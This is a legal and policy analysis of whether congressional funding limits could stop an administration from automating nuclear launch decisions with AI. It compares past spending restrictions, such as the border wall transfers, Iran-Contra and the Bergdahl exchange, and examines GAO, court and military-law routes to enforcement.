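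The gap probably did no harm, because the administration was not trying to lower alert levels. The executive branch has also had to do little to meet the missile floor. When Congress adopted it, the Pentagon already planned to keep 400 deployed missiles under a treaty with Russia. *Command finds stock of Minuteman III silos sufficient prior to Sentinel transition* (Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, September 2025) reported that the Air Force was in no immediate danger of having too few working silos to meet the requirement. Trump did not object to section 1632 when he signed the act, although he objected to two nuclear sections that closely follow it.

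Congress can cite the President's silence as evidence that it may regulate how the nuclear force operates, since the alert level affects how quickly a President can use the missiles. The evidence would be stronger if a President had wanted to lower the alert level but obeyed the rule against it. These rules restrict reductions, which recent Presidents and the Air Force have had less reason to pursue, while an AI ban would restrict something new.

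The floor of 400 missiles may become more of a constraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Removing Arbitrary Deployment Quotas for Nuclear Force Posture* argues that 400 is "not a magic number" and that the country could safely go lower. It notes that George W. Bush's administration cut the force from 500 missiles to 450 mainly to save money. The replacement missile, Sentinel, is late and over budget. If a future President wanted to save money by retiring missiles early, Congress would have to repeal the codified floor, whereas with the old yearly clause it would only have had to leave the clause out.

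### The troop floor in Europe

The fiscal 2026 NDAA also contains a limit that conflicts more directly with what the Trump administration might want. Section 1249 bars the Pentagon from keeping US forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless it first gives Congress a certification and assessments of the effects. A President who completes these steps can keep forces below that number, so the section is a check on hasty withdrawal rather than a firm minimum.

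In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Trump reserved the right to skip those steps. He named section 1249 among several provisions that require a report or certification before military action, and wrote that they apply only when advance notice is "feasible and consistent with the President's constitutional authorities". His administration had used similar language before it ignored the waiting period for leaving the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

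Whether the administration kept to the 76,000-troop floor throughout 2026 is unconfirmed. A single troop count would not be enough to tell, because the section allows a lower number for up to 45 days. An investigator would need figures for the whole period and, if the total stayed below the floor for more than 45 days, would have to check whether the Pentagon had sent Congress the certification.

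The Senate committee evidently still wanted the limit. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes the version in the committee's bill, which would apply the same number to fiscal 2027 money. Its restrictions would last until 31 December 2028 unless the Pentagon completed the certification process earlier. That would cover almost all of the rest of Trump's term without a yearly vote, and it shows that Congress can make a limit last longer than a year without making it permanent. But if an AI ban had an end date, a future President could wait for it to expire.

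### Why some limits lasted

The low-yield research ban was permanent from the start but lasted only ten years. Congress renewed the missile floor eight times before making it permanent, though any of those Congresses could have let it lapse. Whether a limit was written as permanent therefore does not by itself explain how long it lasted. The bigger difference was that the Bush administration wanted to do what the research ban forbade, while no administration since 2017 has tried hard to go below 400 missiles.

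The missile floor also protects the jobs and federal money that missile bases bring to a few states, whose senators therefore have good reason to insist on the clause every year. The ban on low-yield research had supporters in Congress, but it protected no base or contract, and the weapons laboratories stood to gain from its repeal.

An AI ban would at first resemble the missile floor, since the Pentagon says it does not want machines to make launch decisions and would have to change little to comply. Politically, it looks more like the research ban, because no state would lose jobs if it lapsed and companies that sell military software might profit. If the Pentagon came to believe a rival had gained an advantage by automating launch decisions, the ban could quickly lose support.

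A yearly limit is a poor choice because its renewal would depend on members continuing to care about a danger that had not yet appeared. A President, a House majority and 60 senators could still repeal a codified ban if they agreed to. The ban would matter most if a President wanted an automated system and Congress was divided, because a yearly limit could then lapse without a vote on the question, while the codified ban would remain law.

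## How an administration could proceed despite a funding limit

Even while in force, a funding limit may not stop the work Congress meant to stop. An administration can pay for the work with money the limit does not cover, or decide that the work is not what the limit describes, and both are easier with software than with a missile.

Suppose Congress has barred the use of funds to develop, buy, install or operate an AI system that makes launch decisions. Suppose also that STRATCOM uses an AI decision-support tool that assesses warnings and drafts strike options, and that a President wants the tool to send a launch order by itself if an attack has killed everyone with authority to give one. The Pentagon could build this capability as a new program with its own budget line, or add it to the existing tool as an update.

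### Four stages, from research to use

| Stage | As a new program | As an update to the existing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Needs its own line in the research budget | The current software team does the work with money for improving the tool |
| Purchase | Needs contracts for software and equipment | Existing licenses and support contracts may cover everything |
| Installation | Needs new links to sensors and message systems, with testing | Needs new links only if the tool is separate from the message system |
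| Use | Needs crews and technicians to run it | The same crews run it for the same pay |

At the research stage, a new program is hard to hide from the committees that fund it. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, defines a program as the most specific item in the budget documents, including classified annexes. A software update, by contrast, would fall within an item the committees had already approved. GAO reviewed a similar case involving a missile-defense radar planned for Hawaii. It found that the Pentagon had acted within its discretion when it spent the radar's money on components, software and environmental reviews, and that none of this spending was a transfer or reprogramming. Congress had not banned that software, so the decision would not excuse violating a ban. But it suggests that the Pentagon can do a lot of software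 work within an approved program without triggering the rules on moving money.

The Pentagon may have already bought an AI model before anyone proposes using it in launch decisions. According to Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Trump's June 2026 memorandum directed the Pentagon to bring in advanced AI models from several vendors faster. A general-purpose model licensed for routine analysis might later be able to assess an attack. Since fiscal 2021, Congress has also let some software programs fund research, purchase and operation from a single budget line. This suits the way developers work, but it means officials don't have to request a different kind of money as the software moves between stages.

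An update is most likely to be discovered when it is installed. If the tool has no connection to the system that sends launch messages, engineers have to build one and officials have to test and certify it. That work leaves contracts, test plans and witnesses. If the Pentagon has already connected the tool so that it can draft a message for an officer to send, the remaining change might be to remove the officer's confirmation.

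Using a new AI function costs very little, and no budget line would show that a crew had switched it on, because Congress tracks operating money and military pay by whole accounts instead of by project.

A funding limit therefore works best against a new program and worst against an update, mostly because an update is harder to detect. An official who approved either one would violate the limit in this example, since the engineers' wages and the contractor's fees are funds used to develop or install the function. But Congress would probably find out about the update only if someone told it.

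### Whether a salary is enough

Some lawyers would say that a well-worded funding limit covers the use of AI even when nothing is left to buy, because every official act takes the time of publicly paid staff. GAO reasoned this way in 2011, when it counted staff time in the cost of the science office's meetings.

Congress has also legislated on the assumption that a funding limit covers the salaries of employees who do the barred work. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) describes a clause in the November 2025 stopgap law that barred using any federal funds to start, carry out or give notice of certain layoffs. Sending a layoff notice costs almost nothing beyond the salary of the employee who sends it, so the clause would have had little effect if salaries did not count.

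The argument is stronger for nuclear crews because their pay comes from new money every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a November draft of the fiscal 2027 act, begins with pay for each service, including $42.9 billion for the active-duty Navy and $40.5 billion for the Air Force. These two services operate the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so even a limit on one year's defense act would normally cover the people who ran an automated launch system.

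An administration would argue that the AI function uses no money because a missile officer earns the same pay on the same shift whether it is on or off. This argument is weak under GAO's approach, but an agency's own lawyers might accept it. A fully automated system poses a harder problem for the funding limit because it needs the least human work at the moment of launch. A lawyer could point to earlier spending on switching the system on and maintaining it, but the clause would have to cover that work.

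The 2023 bill that Lieu and Markey sponsored has this weakness. It would have barred spending to use an autonomous weapons system for a launch, but it did not mention developing, buying or installing one. Read literally, it covers only use, so an administration could build the whole system and argue that it had not yet spent any money on what the bill prohibits. The clause on the science office was stricter because it also covered development and planning.

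### Which money the words cover

A limit also has to identify the money it restricts. The draft fiscal 2027 defense appropriations bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) published in June uses several wordings to do this, all in provisions on other subjects. The bill had not become law by early December.

| Wording in the House draft | Subject of the clause | Main gaps if Congress used it for AI |
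|---|---|---|
| "available in this Act" (section 8014) | Reducing the number of strategic missiles, bombers and launchers | Money from earlier years, reconciliation and other agencies' acts |
| "this or any other Act, including prior year Acts" (section 8012) | A Pentagon modernization account | Money from later acts, and probably gifts |
| "available to the department from any source" in the current fiscal year (section 8025(c)) | Certain spending by defense research centers | Other agencies' money, and anything in later years |
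| "this Act, or any subsequent Act" funding the department (section 8035) | Buying American flags | Money from earlier years and other agencies' acts |

The draft's limit on shrinking the nuclear force would apply only to one act's money, while its rule on where the Pentagon gets its flags would apply to every later defense appropriations act. The drafters know how to write a broader clause, but they often limit a provision to "this Act" because House rules generally keep new law out of spending bills and allow limits only on the money in the bill itself.

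A nuclear rule that limits only funds from "this Act" would miss money that other acts provide to other agencies, as well as money from other years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that other bills fund nuclear weapons programs. Those bills pay for the Energy Department's laboratories, which design the warheads and have powerful computers of their own. Another act pays for most of the White House staff.

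By itself, the phrase "this or any other Act" covers only one fiscal year's appropriations, which is presumably why the House drafters added the words about earlier years in section 8012.

Combining several bills into one package would not help much either. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, that Senate leaders might pass the NDAA together with a stopgap spending law. Such packages usually specify that "this Act", in one division, means only that division. The negotiators were also considering a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran, which would raise the same question about funds the Pentagon already has.

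### Unspent money and reconciliation

A limit that covers only funds from "this Act" leaves out very large sums. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier acts that it could still commit. Research money normally lasts two years, so a limit on fiscal 2027 money would leave the Pentagon free to use fiscal 2026 research money until 30 September 2027. Stopgap laws have a similar gap. The November 2025 law stopped the Pentagon from starting new research programs with fiscal 2026 funds, but not with funds from earlier years.

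Money from budget reconciliation lasts longer. The July 2025 reconciliation law provided $156.2 billion for defense, available through fiscal 2029, so the President who takes office in January 2029 would have about eight months to commit whatever is left. The Senate committee complained that the government had committed only half of the money almost a year after the law passed. A limit in a yearly defense act would not apply to the uncommitted money unless Congress wrote it to cover that money.

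An administration would still have to find money whose stated purpose fitted the work. The law gives each amount a purpose, but it is often broad enough to cover many projects. The Trump administration asked for a further $350 billion through reconciliation for fiscal 2027. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* found that about $103 billion of the request was for new technology and autonomy, including AI. About 70% of the total request would have gone to accounts that the Secretary's office manages, with little public detail about the activities. An AI launch function would be much easier to hide in those accounts than in an ordinary research budget.

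Congress is unlikely to approve that request. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, saying a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". In January Republicans will also lose the majorities they would need to pass one on party lines. The older money is the more realistic source. An administration could lawfully use it under a clause limited to "this Act" but not under Lieu's "any fiscal year" wording.

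### Transfers and the border wall

A transfer moves money between appropriation accounts, while reprogramming moves it between purposes within one account. The Pentagon can make smaller reprogramming changes without asking the committees first. The House draft would cap transfers at $3 billion, well below the $8 billion allowed under the fiscal 2025 act. The Senate committee's NDAA would let the Secretary move up to $6 billion among the amounts it authorizes, according to PRIA. None of these ceilings would stop a software project, since a $30 million project would use 1% of the lowest one.

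The conditions on transfers matter more. Section 8005 of the House draft would let the Pentagon transfer money only for a higher-priority item based on "unforeseen military requirements", and never for an item that Congress has denied. Section 8006 would make the committees' tables of project-level changes legally binding and mostly stop the Pentagon from transferring research and procurement money listed in them. In 2019, the Trump administration's lawyers interpreted the older conditions very loosely.

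That February, after a 35-day partial shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border. He had wanted $5.7 billion. He signed the act, declared a national emergency and turned to the Pentagon's money:

- **Counter-drug money, 2019.** The Pentagon transferred $2.5 billion into its counter-drug account under that year's version of section 8005. A separate law let it build fences across smuggling routes for other agencies.
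- **Military construction, 2019.** It took $3.6 billion from 127 construction projects under a law on building in national emergencies.
- **Counter-drug money, 2020.** It transferred another $3.8 billion, much of it from aircraft programs and equipment for the National Guard and reserves.

The $9.9 billion total was more than three times what Congress provided for barriers in those two years. Opponents said that Congress had denied the item by refusing Trump's request. The administration replied that Congress had refused money to the Department of Homeland Security and had never considered, let alone denied, a Pentagon request for counter-drug fencing. GAO accepted that argument in September 2019, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 2020. Both chambers voted twice to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Supreme Court allowed construction to continue during the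 litigation, and President Biden halted it in January 2021, before the justices decided whether the transfers were lawful.

The Pentagon could probably use the same method for NC3 if Congress merely left an AI launch function out of the budget. If the Pentagon never requested the function by name, its lawyers could argue that Congress never denied it. Withholding money is therefore less secure than it looks, even though it leaves OLC no condition to disregard.

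An express funding limit would make the situation different from 2019, when no statute barred the Pentagon from spending on border fences and one expressly allowed it. Transferring money between accounts does not remove a limit on how the Pentagon may use it, so a transfer would accomplish nothing if the clause covered the Pentagon's funds generally. The emergency construction law would also be of little use, because it might pay for a bunker or an antenna but hardly for software.

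### Research money for military pay

In October 2025 the Trump administration spent money on a different purpose without transferring it. The government had shut down on 1 October, and the account for military pay had expired. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Use of Available Department of War Funds*, issued on 15 October, Trump (2025) ordered the Secretary to pay the troops from any available funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay.

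The Pentagon drew on about $8 billion in research money to pay troops during a government shutdown, according to *Pentagon transfers $8B in R&D funds to pay troops amid government shutdown* (Bertuca, 2025). Barchart put the amount it actually used for that payday at $6.5 billion. *White House finds 11th-hour shutdown workaround to pay troops* (Axios, 2025) reported that the budget office found about $5.3 billion for the next payday: $2.5 billion in housing money from the reconciliation law, $1.4 billion from research and $1.4 billion from shipbuilding.

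The Pentagon charged salaries directly to the research account, although Bertuca's headline implies a transfer. *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* (Kogan, 2025) explains that money transferred into the expired pay account would have expired too. A senior official told Roll Call that research needs personnel and that Congress had always meant to keep the military funded (*Trump's military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending*, 2025). The official also appealed to the President's duties as Commander in Chief.

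Kogan, a former Democratic budget official, calls the payments plainly illegal, and his argument is stronger than the administration's. If the administration can pay any soldier with research money because some soldiers help with research, the purposes Congress writes into appropriations mean very little. The administration also relaxed its own limits. Roll Call reported that the administration had avoided reconciliation money, which lasts five years, because the Constitution limits army appropriations to two. Two weeks later the budget office used some of that money for housing allowances, which were closer to its purpose, but the money still had a five-year term.

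The troops got their pay, and few politicians wanted to object. The law that ended the shutdown in November covered certain obligations from the funding gap, which arguably let the Pentagon charge the pay to new appropriations afterwards. In December the legal group Democracy Forward wrote to GAO about *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025) during the shutdown. GAO does not appear to have ruled on the troop payments.

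The "reasonable, logical relationship" test would be easy to meet for NC3, because launch software is much more closely related to nuclear command funding than a sergeant's pay is to research funding. An administration could use the test to justify paying for an AI function that Congress had never mentioned. That argument should fail against an express ban, because once Congress has forbidden a purpose, its relationship to a permitted one is irrelevant. Kogan makes a similar distinction when he ranks spending on an activity that Congress has not allowed as worse than paying for an allowed activity from the wrong account. To get past a ban, the administration would need its other argument, about the Commander in Chief.

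### Iran–Contra

Reagan administration officials faced an express ban and looked for money and staff that it did not cover. Representative Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a series of limits on American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" that government. The administration kept funding the Contras, saying its purpose was to stop Nicaragua from sending arms to rebels in El Salvador. In December 1983 Congress capped the aid at $24 million.

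The strictest version of the Boland Amendment, passed in October 1984, covered funds available to the CIA, the Pentagon or any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". It barred spending that had the purpose or effect of supporting military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. Because this wording made it hard to argue about motives, officials argued instead about which agencies the law covered. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the President, took over support for the operations, and in 1985 the lawyer for a White House intelligence board advised that the law did not apply to the council.

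The congressional committees that investigated the Iran-Contra affair reported in 1987 that the President and his staff had secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries, mainly Saudi Arabia. Another $2.7 million came from private donors, and at least $3.8 million came from the profits on secret arms sales to Iran. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, ran the operation through a network of private companies.

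The scheme collapsed in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and the arms sales became public. By then Congress had approved $100 million in new aid. Prosecutors won 11 convictions for offenses such as lying to Congress and withholding evidence. Courts overturned two, including North's, and President George H.W. Bush pardoned several of the officials in 1992. Nobody was convicted of violating the Boland amendments, which carried no criminal penalty of their own.

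Anyone could have argued from the start that North's salary brought his work under the limit. He was on active duty and the Pentagon paid him, so his work used funds available to the Pentagon whether or not the clause covered the council. That was a good reading of the clause, but it made no difference while Congress did not know what North was doing.

Neither half of the scheme would help an administration much with NC3. A company might donate a model, and White House staff might commission research if a limit covered only the Defense Department. Outsiders could supply the cash and weapons the Contras needed, but an automated launch function needs access to military sensors, message systems and missiles. Service members and defense contractors control that access, so installing and using the function would still require Pentagon money. The scheme is a real danger only in the early stages,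 and only if the clause names too few agencies.

### Secret programs and "support"

Classifying a program does not exempt it from a funding limit. The ordinary defense accounts include money for secret programs, with the details in a classified annex. The House draft would make the tables in that annex as binding as the text of the act. Special access programs have tighter controls than ordinary secret programs, and the draft would also require the Pentagon to notify the defense committees 30 days before starting one or materially changing its scope. Adding a launch function to a secret decision-support tool would surely be a material change, though the Pentagon would make that judgment.

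Secrecy mainly reduces the number of people who can object. For the most sensitive programs, a standing law lets the Secretary withhold the usual reports and brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. Those members could not describe the program to their colleagues or the public, and they might have trouble judging from a short briefing whether the software advised the President or made the decision in the President's place.

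The Pentagon could pay for the function openly from the tool's regular budget if the administration's lawyers concluded that the function only "supports" a decision the President had already made by ordering a launch in advance. That is a poor reading of most of the proposed texts, but under it the Pentagon would not have to transfer money or request a new program, and the description in its budget request could stay the same as the year before.

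## Who could enforce the limit

If the Pentagon broke an AI funding limit, it would probably do so inside a classified program, and no one could object until the violation was discovered. GAO, prosecutors and judges would mostly act after the Pentagon had spent the money. Program managers, military lawyers and commanders could act sooner, because the Pentagon would need them to build and run the system, but they would risk their careers by doing so.

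### The Antideficiency Act in practice

GAO treats the amount available for a barred purpose as zero, so spending even a dollar on a forbidden launch system would violate the Antideficiency Act. The act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property, so it would be harder for a company to donate its engineers' time.

An agency can suspend an employee without pay or remove them from office for violating the act, according to GAO. A knowing and willful violation is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. The agency head must report any violation immediately and send GAO a copy of the report.

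Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under the act. American Action Forum, a policy group, cites GAO for this. It counted only eight employees, including one naval officer, whom agencies had suspended or removed since 2005. Legal experts told Roll Call (2025) much the same, and most violations are inadvertent. The threat of criminal penalties still has some effect on officials. American Action Forum quotes an IRS employee who said of the act and its penalties, "we take it very seriously."

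A prosecution over an AI launch system would be especially unlikely because the Justice Department decides whom to charge, and OLC, one of its own offices, might have approved the spending. Prosecutors could hardly show that an official who relied on OLC's advice had broken the law willfully. A later administration could still bring charges, since the usual time limit for charging federal crimes is five years, but the outgoing President could pardon everyone involved. GAO has asked Congress to require the Justice Department to report whether it will prosecute the violations that agencies disclose.

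Agencies also investigate themselves, sometimes very slowly. In October 2024 the Labor Department reported that it had spent $498,095 in September 2017 without giving Congress the advance notice the law required. That seven-year delay is nearly as long as two presidential terms. The report was one of nine that GAO listed for fiscal 2025, three of which involved spending against a statutory restriction. An agency that considered an AI ban unconstitutional would probably deny that it had anything to report.

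### The Bergdahl exchange

The best precedent for how a military funding limit is enforced is a 2014 prisoner exchange. Section 1035 of the fiscal 2014 NDAA let the Secretary of Defense transfer Guantánamo Bay detainees to another country after making certain security findings, and required the Secretary to notify congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand. Section 8111 of that year's defense appropriations act barred using the act's funds for any transfer "except in accordance with" section 1035. When President Obama signed the NDAA, he objected that its detainee rules would sometimes be unconstitutional, because he needed to be able to act swiftly in negotiations.

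On 31 May 2014 the Pentagon sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had held for almost five years. The Secretary's letters to the committees were dated the same day. Committee leaders learned of the exchange by telephone that day or the next, and received the letters on 2 June.

Nine Republican senators asked GAO for a legal opinion, which it issued ten weeks later, on 21 August. GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the Pentagon had violated section 8111 and, as a result, the Antideficiency Act. The violations involved $988,400 from the Army's operating account.

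The Pentagon argued that section 8111 blocked only unlawful transfers, and that this one was lawful because the Secretary had made the required findings, whether or not he gave notice. GAO answered that this reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon also argued that waiting 30 days would have unconstitutionally interfered with the President's duty to protect Americans abroad and members of the armed forces. GAO declined to rule on the constitutional question, as it had in the dispute over the science office and China. The Spokesman-Review article *GAO lawyer* reports that, after the decision came out, a Pentagon spokesman said the exchange was lawful and that the Justice Department agreed.

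No official is known to have faced discipline or charges. In September the House passed a resolution condemning the administration, but it had no legal force.

An AI launch system would be harder to excuse than the Bergdahl exchange. The exchange was a single act on behalf of a captured soldier, and many people who disliked how Obama did it were glad to have Bergdahl back. A launch system would take years of spending to build and run, and each contract would be a new violation. But the Pentagon could again argue that it was protecting American lives, this time through an automated response, or that it had met the important conditions and missed only a procedural one. GAO's finding also depended on section 8111. If Congress had enacted only the notice rule in the NDAA, GAO would have had a much weaker basis for finding a spending violation.

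### GAO and refusals to spend

GAO can ask for records, publish a legal decision and tell an agency to report a violation, but it cannot stop a payment or punish anyone. Its decisions therefore have an effect only if agencies and Congress take them seriously. The Trump administration has dismissed them, arguing that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive.

Most of their disputes in 2025 and 2026 have been about money the administration refused to spend. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who asks Congress to cancel funds may withhold them for up to 45 days while it decides, but must release them if it does not agree. On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump proposed to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programs, so the money would expire before Congress could act. GAO's *Impoundment Control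 Act of 1974* (2026) concluded four days later that the law did not permit this. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported that the White House budget director, Russ Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan", and that the opinion would probably have no practical effect unless GAO sued.

The 1974 law lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, sue to release money that a President is unlawfully withholding, after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days. It gives GAO no power to sue over money that an agency spends against an AI ban. A judge can order an agency to release withheld money if the case comes before the money expires, but an order to stop spending is of little use once the Pentagon has finished the software.

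Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated* points out that violating the impoundment law carries no penalties, whereas spending against a ban falls under the Antideficiency Act, which does carry them. It also found that the Comptroller General had used the power to sue under the impoundment law only once, in 1975, and that the case became moot when the funding was restored. A GAO spokesperson told MeriTalk that a lawsuit was still a "last resort".

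GAO may soon have a leader who is less willing to challenge the executive branch. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies, as Comptroller General. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented to nominate a senior White House budget official for the job. The term is 15 years, and the President cannot remove the Comptroller General. Goldsmith (2026), in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*, warns that Ueland could control GAO's legal decisions and choose which investigations get resources. His protection from removal and his 15 or more years as a Senate aide may make him more independent than expected. But Congress has little reason to count on that, because he has supported "restoring impoundment authority".

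A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by 1 December. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* that Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a group vote on nominees. Republicans would therefore need to confirm him separately before Democrats take over the Senate in January. The outcome matters for an AI funding limit because a Comptroller General who did not want to find violations would remove much of the limit's advantage over a direct prohibition.

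Congress can also enforce the limit itself by holding hearings, issuing subpoenas, delaying nominations or cutting an office's budget. It cut the White House science office's budget by about a third after the meetings with China. Budget cuts would be a clumsy response to a problem in NC3, since few members would want to cut money for missile warning, but they could cut the budget of the Secretary's office instead.

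### Who could sue

A court could order the Pentagon to stop violating the limit, but few people could bring the case. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. The plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal right to bring that kind of suit. Even then, judges will refuse to hear the case if they consider it a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that no legal standard can settle.

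Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members sued to overturn a law that let the President cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the alleged loss of power fell on Congress as a whole and the members had suffered no personal injury. The Court also gave some weight to the fact that neither chamber had authorized them to sue. A senator who sued the Pentagon for ignoring an AI ban would probably lose for the same reason.

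A whole chamber of Congress has a better chance of establishing standing. The House sued in 2019 over the money moved to the border wall, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that it had standing to argue that the administration was spending without an appropriation, but not that officials had violated ordinary statutes. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2021, so it does not bind later courts. If other courts adopt its reasoning, the House could sue over an AI funding limit more easily than over a direct prohibition. The new House majority could vote to bring such a suit from January 2027 if it knew of a violation.

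Private groups challenging the border wall could show an injury, because Sierra Club members used the land where the barriers would go, but it was disputed whether they had a cause of action. In July 2019 the Supreme Court let construction continue because the government had made "a sufficient showing at this stage" that they did not. The next year an appeals court ruled that they did. The justices agreed to decide the question, but vacated that ruling too after Biden's policy ended the dispute.

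The same issue returned after Trump froze foreign aid in January 2025. In the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), two of three judges held that aid groups had been injured but had no right to sue over the withheld money. The majority reasoned that plaintiffs cannot recast a claim that the President broke a statute as a constitutional one, and that only the Comptroller General can sue to enforce the 1974 law. Criticism published with an order of the full D.C. Circuit (2025), issued later in the same month as the ruling, called the ruling "unprecedented".

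In September the Supreme Court considered a related order, in which a district judge had told the administration to commit about $10.5 billion in expiring aid. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the administration had proposed to cancel $4 billion of it. The justices let the administration withhold the $4 billion because it had "made a sufficient showing" that the law did not allow the suit, but said this was not a final decision.

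These rulings would hinder lawsuits over an AI ban less than they hindered the foreign aid suits. Congress had written a special procedure for withheld money, but it has none for money spent in violation of a ban, so a court would have less reason to conclude that Congress meant to bar other plaintiffs from suing. The D.C. Circuit also said that courts can still review action that violates "a clear and mandatory statutory prohibition". A clause saying that the Pentagon "may not use" AI for launch decisions would fit that description. In the aid case, the government had also dropped any argument that the statutes were unconstitutional. A President who defended a launch system only by invoking the command power would be closer to Truman's position when he seized the steel mills, and the mill owners were able to sue.

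The general law on suits against federal agencies does not cover "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". A judge could therefore review a peacetime software contract more easily than a wartime order to switch the software on.

Judges have often used the political question doctrine to avoid ruling on military operations. In July 1973 Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers persuaded a district judge to order the military to stop bombing Cambodia. Higher courts suspended the order before it took effect. Justice William Douglas restored it on 4 August, but the other justices overruled him the same day. An appeals court then ruled that the dispute was a political question. The bombing ended only when Congress's funding cut-off took effect later that month.

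An explicit ban would help a plaintiff overcome this doctrine. In 2012, in an earlier round of the Jerusalem passport dispute, the Supreme Court held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges. A court applying an AI ban would have to interpret a few words of the statute and find out what the software did, but would not have to judge whether the system was a good idea. Finding out what the software did would be difficult, though, if the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court.

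### Injury from a secret program

A faulty launch system would endanger everyone, but a danger everyone shares does not normally give anyone standing to sue. In 1974 the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who wanted the CIA's budget published. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that this might mean nobody could bring the claim, and took that as a sign that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the voters. In 2013 the Court rejected a suit over secret surveillance by lawyers, journalists and rights groups because they could not prove that the government was about to intercept their communications.

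People who live near the weapons have not had much more success in court. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered whether the Navy had to publish an environmental study of a site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there, and the Court concluded that judges could not examine whether the Navy had complied with the law. In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, brought a suit closer to the AI question. He argued that a policy of launching missiles on a computer warning would unlawfully give the decision to machines. The courts dismissed the case without ruling on that argument.

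A few people could show a more personal injury. A losing bidder could complain that the Pentagon had awarded an illegal contract, though it would usually want the contract for itself. A program manager fired for refusing to sign would have lost a salary. An officer who only disagreed with the program would have more trouble. In 2016 an Army captain, Nathan Smith, asked a court to decide whether the war against the Islamic State was legal, since he had sworn to defend the Constitution. The judge found that Smith had no standing and that the question was political. The most likely way for a court to reach the merits would be for the Pentagon to punish someone for refusing an order, because that person could raise the ban as a defense.

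### Orders to build, install and activate

People inside the system do not need legal standing to refuse to violate the limit. A funding limit would be most useful to program managers and contracting officers, because they approve payments and the limit would make some of those payments illegal. It would be less useful to a missile officer ordered to switch on a system the Pentagon had already installed, since she might not see how the order involved money. A direct prohibition would give her a clearer reason to object.

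Under military law, an order that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute is unlawful. Someone who obeys it cannot use the order as a defense if they knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. But the rules for courts-martial allow an inference that orders are lawful, so someone who disobeys does so "at the peril of the subordinate." The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Section 1638 only states a policy, so an order today to install an automated launch system would not break any statute, and refusing it would be very risky. A plainly worded ban would make refusal much safer, though a ban that left room for argument about who makes the "decision" would help less.

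In 1995, Army medic Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia, arguing that the deployment was illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and the military courts treated the legality of the deployment as a political question. An explicit ban would give an officer a stronger case for refusing than New had, but the officer could not be sure beforehand that it would succeed.

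Senators asked about nuclear orders at a Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 14 November 2017. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led STRATCOM, testified that the military must follow legal orders and may refuse illegal ones, including nuclear ones. When a senator asked what would happen after a commander objected, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, thought a President could tell the Secretary of Defense to order the commander to proceed, and could replace either one for refusing. A few days later General John Hyten, who then led STRATCOM, said he would tell a President that an order was illegal and then work out legal options.

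Both officers were talking mainly about the law of armed conflict, whose tests are hard to apply in a few minutes. An AI ban would be easier to apply because an officer could know months ahead that connecting certain software was forbidden.

The biggest legal obstacle to enforcement would be an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) that the system was lawful, because a military lawyer who advised against the system would then contradict the executive branch's official position. In November 2025 The Washington Post reported that OLC had concluded, in an opinion on strikes against suspected drug boats, that personnel who took part would not be exposed to prosecution. A similar opinion on an AI launch system would reassure personnel who took part and isolate anyone who refused.

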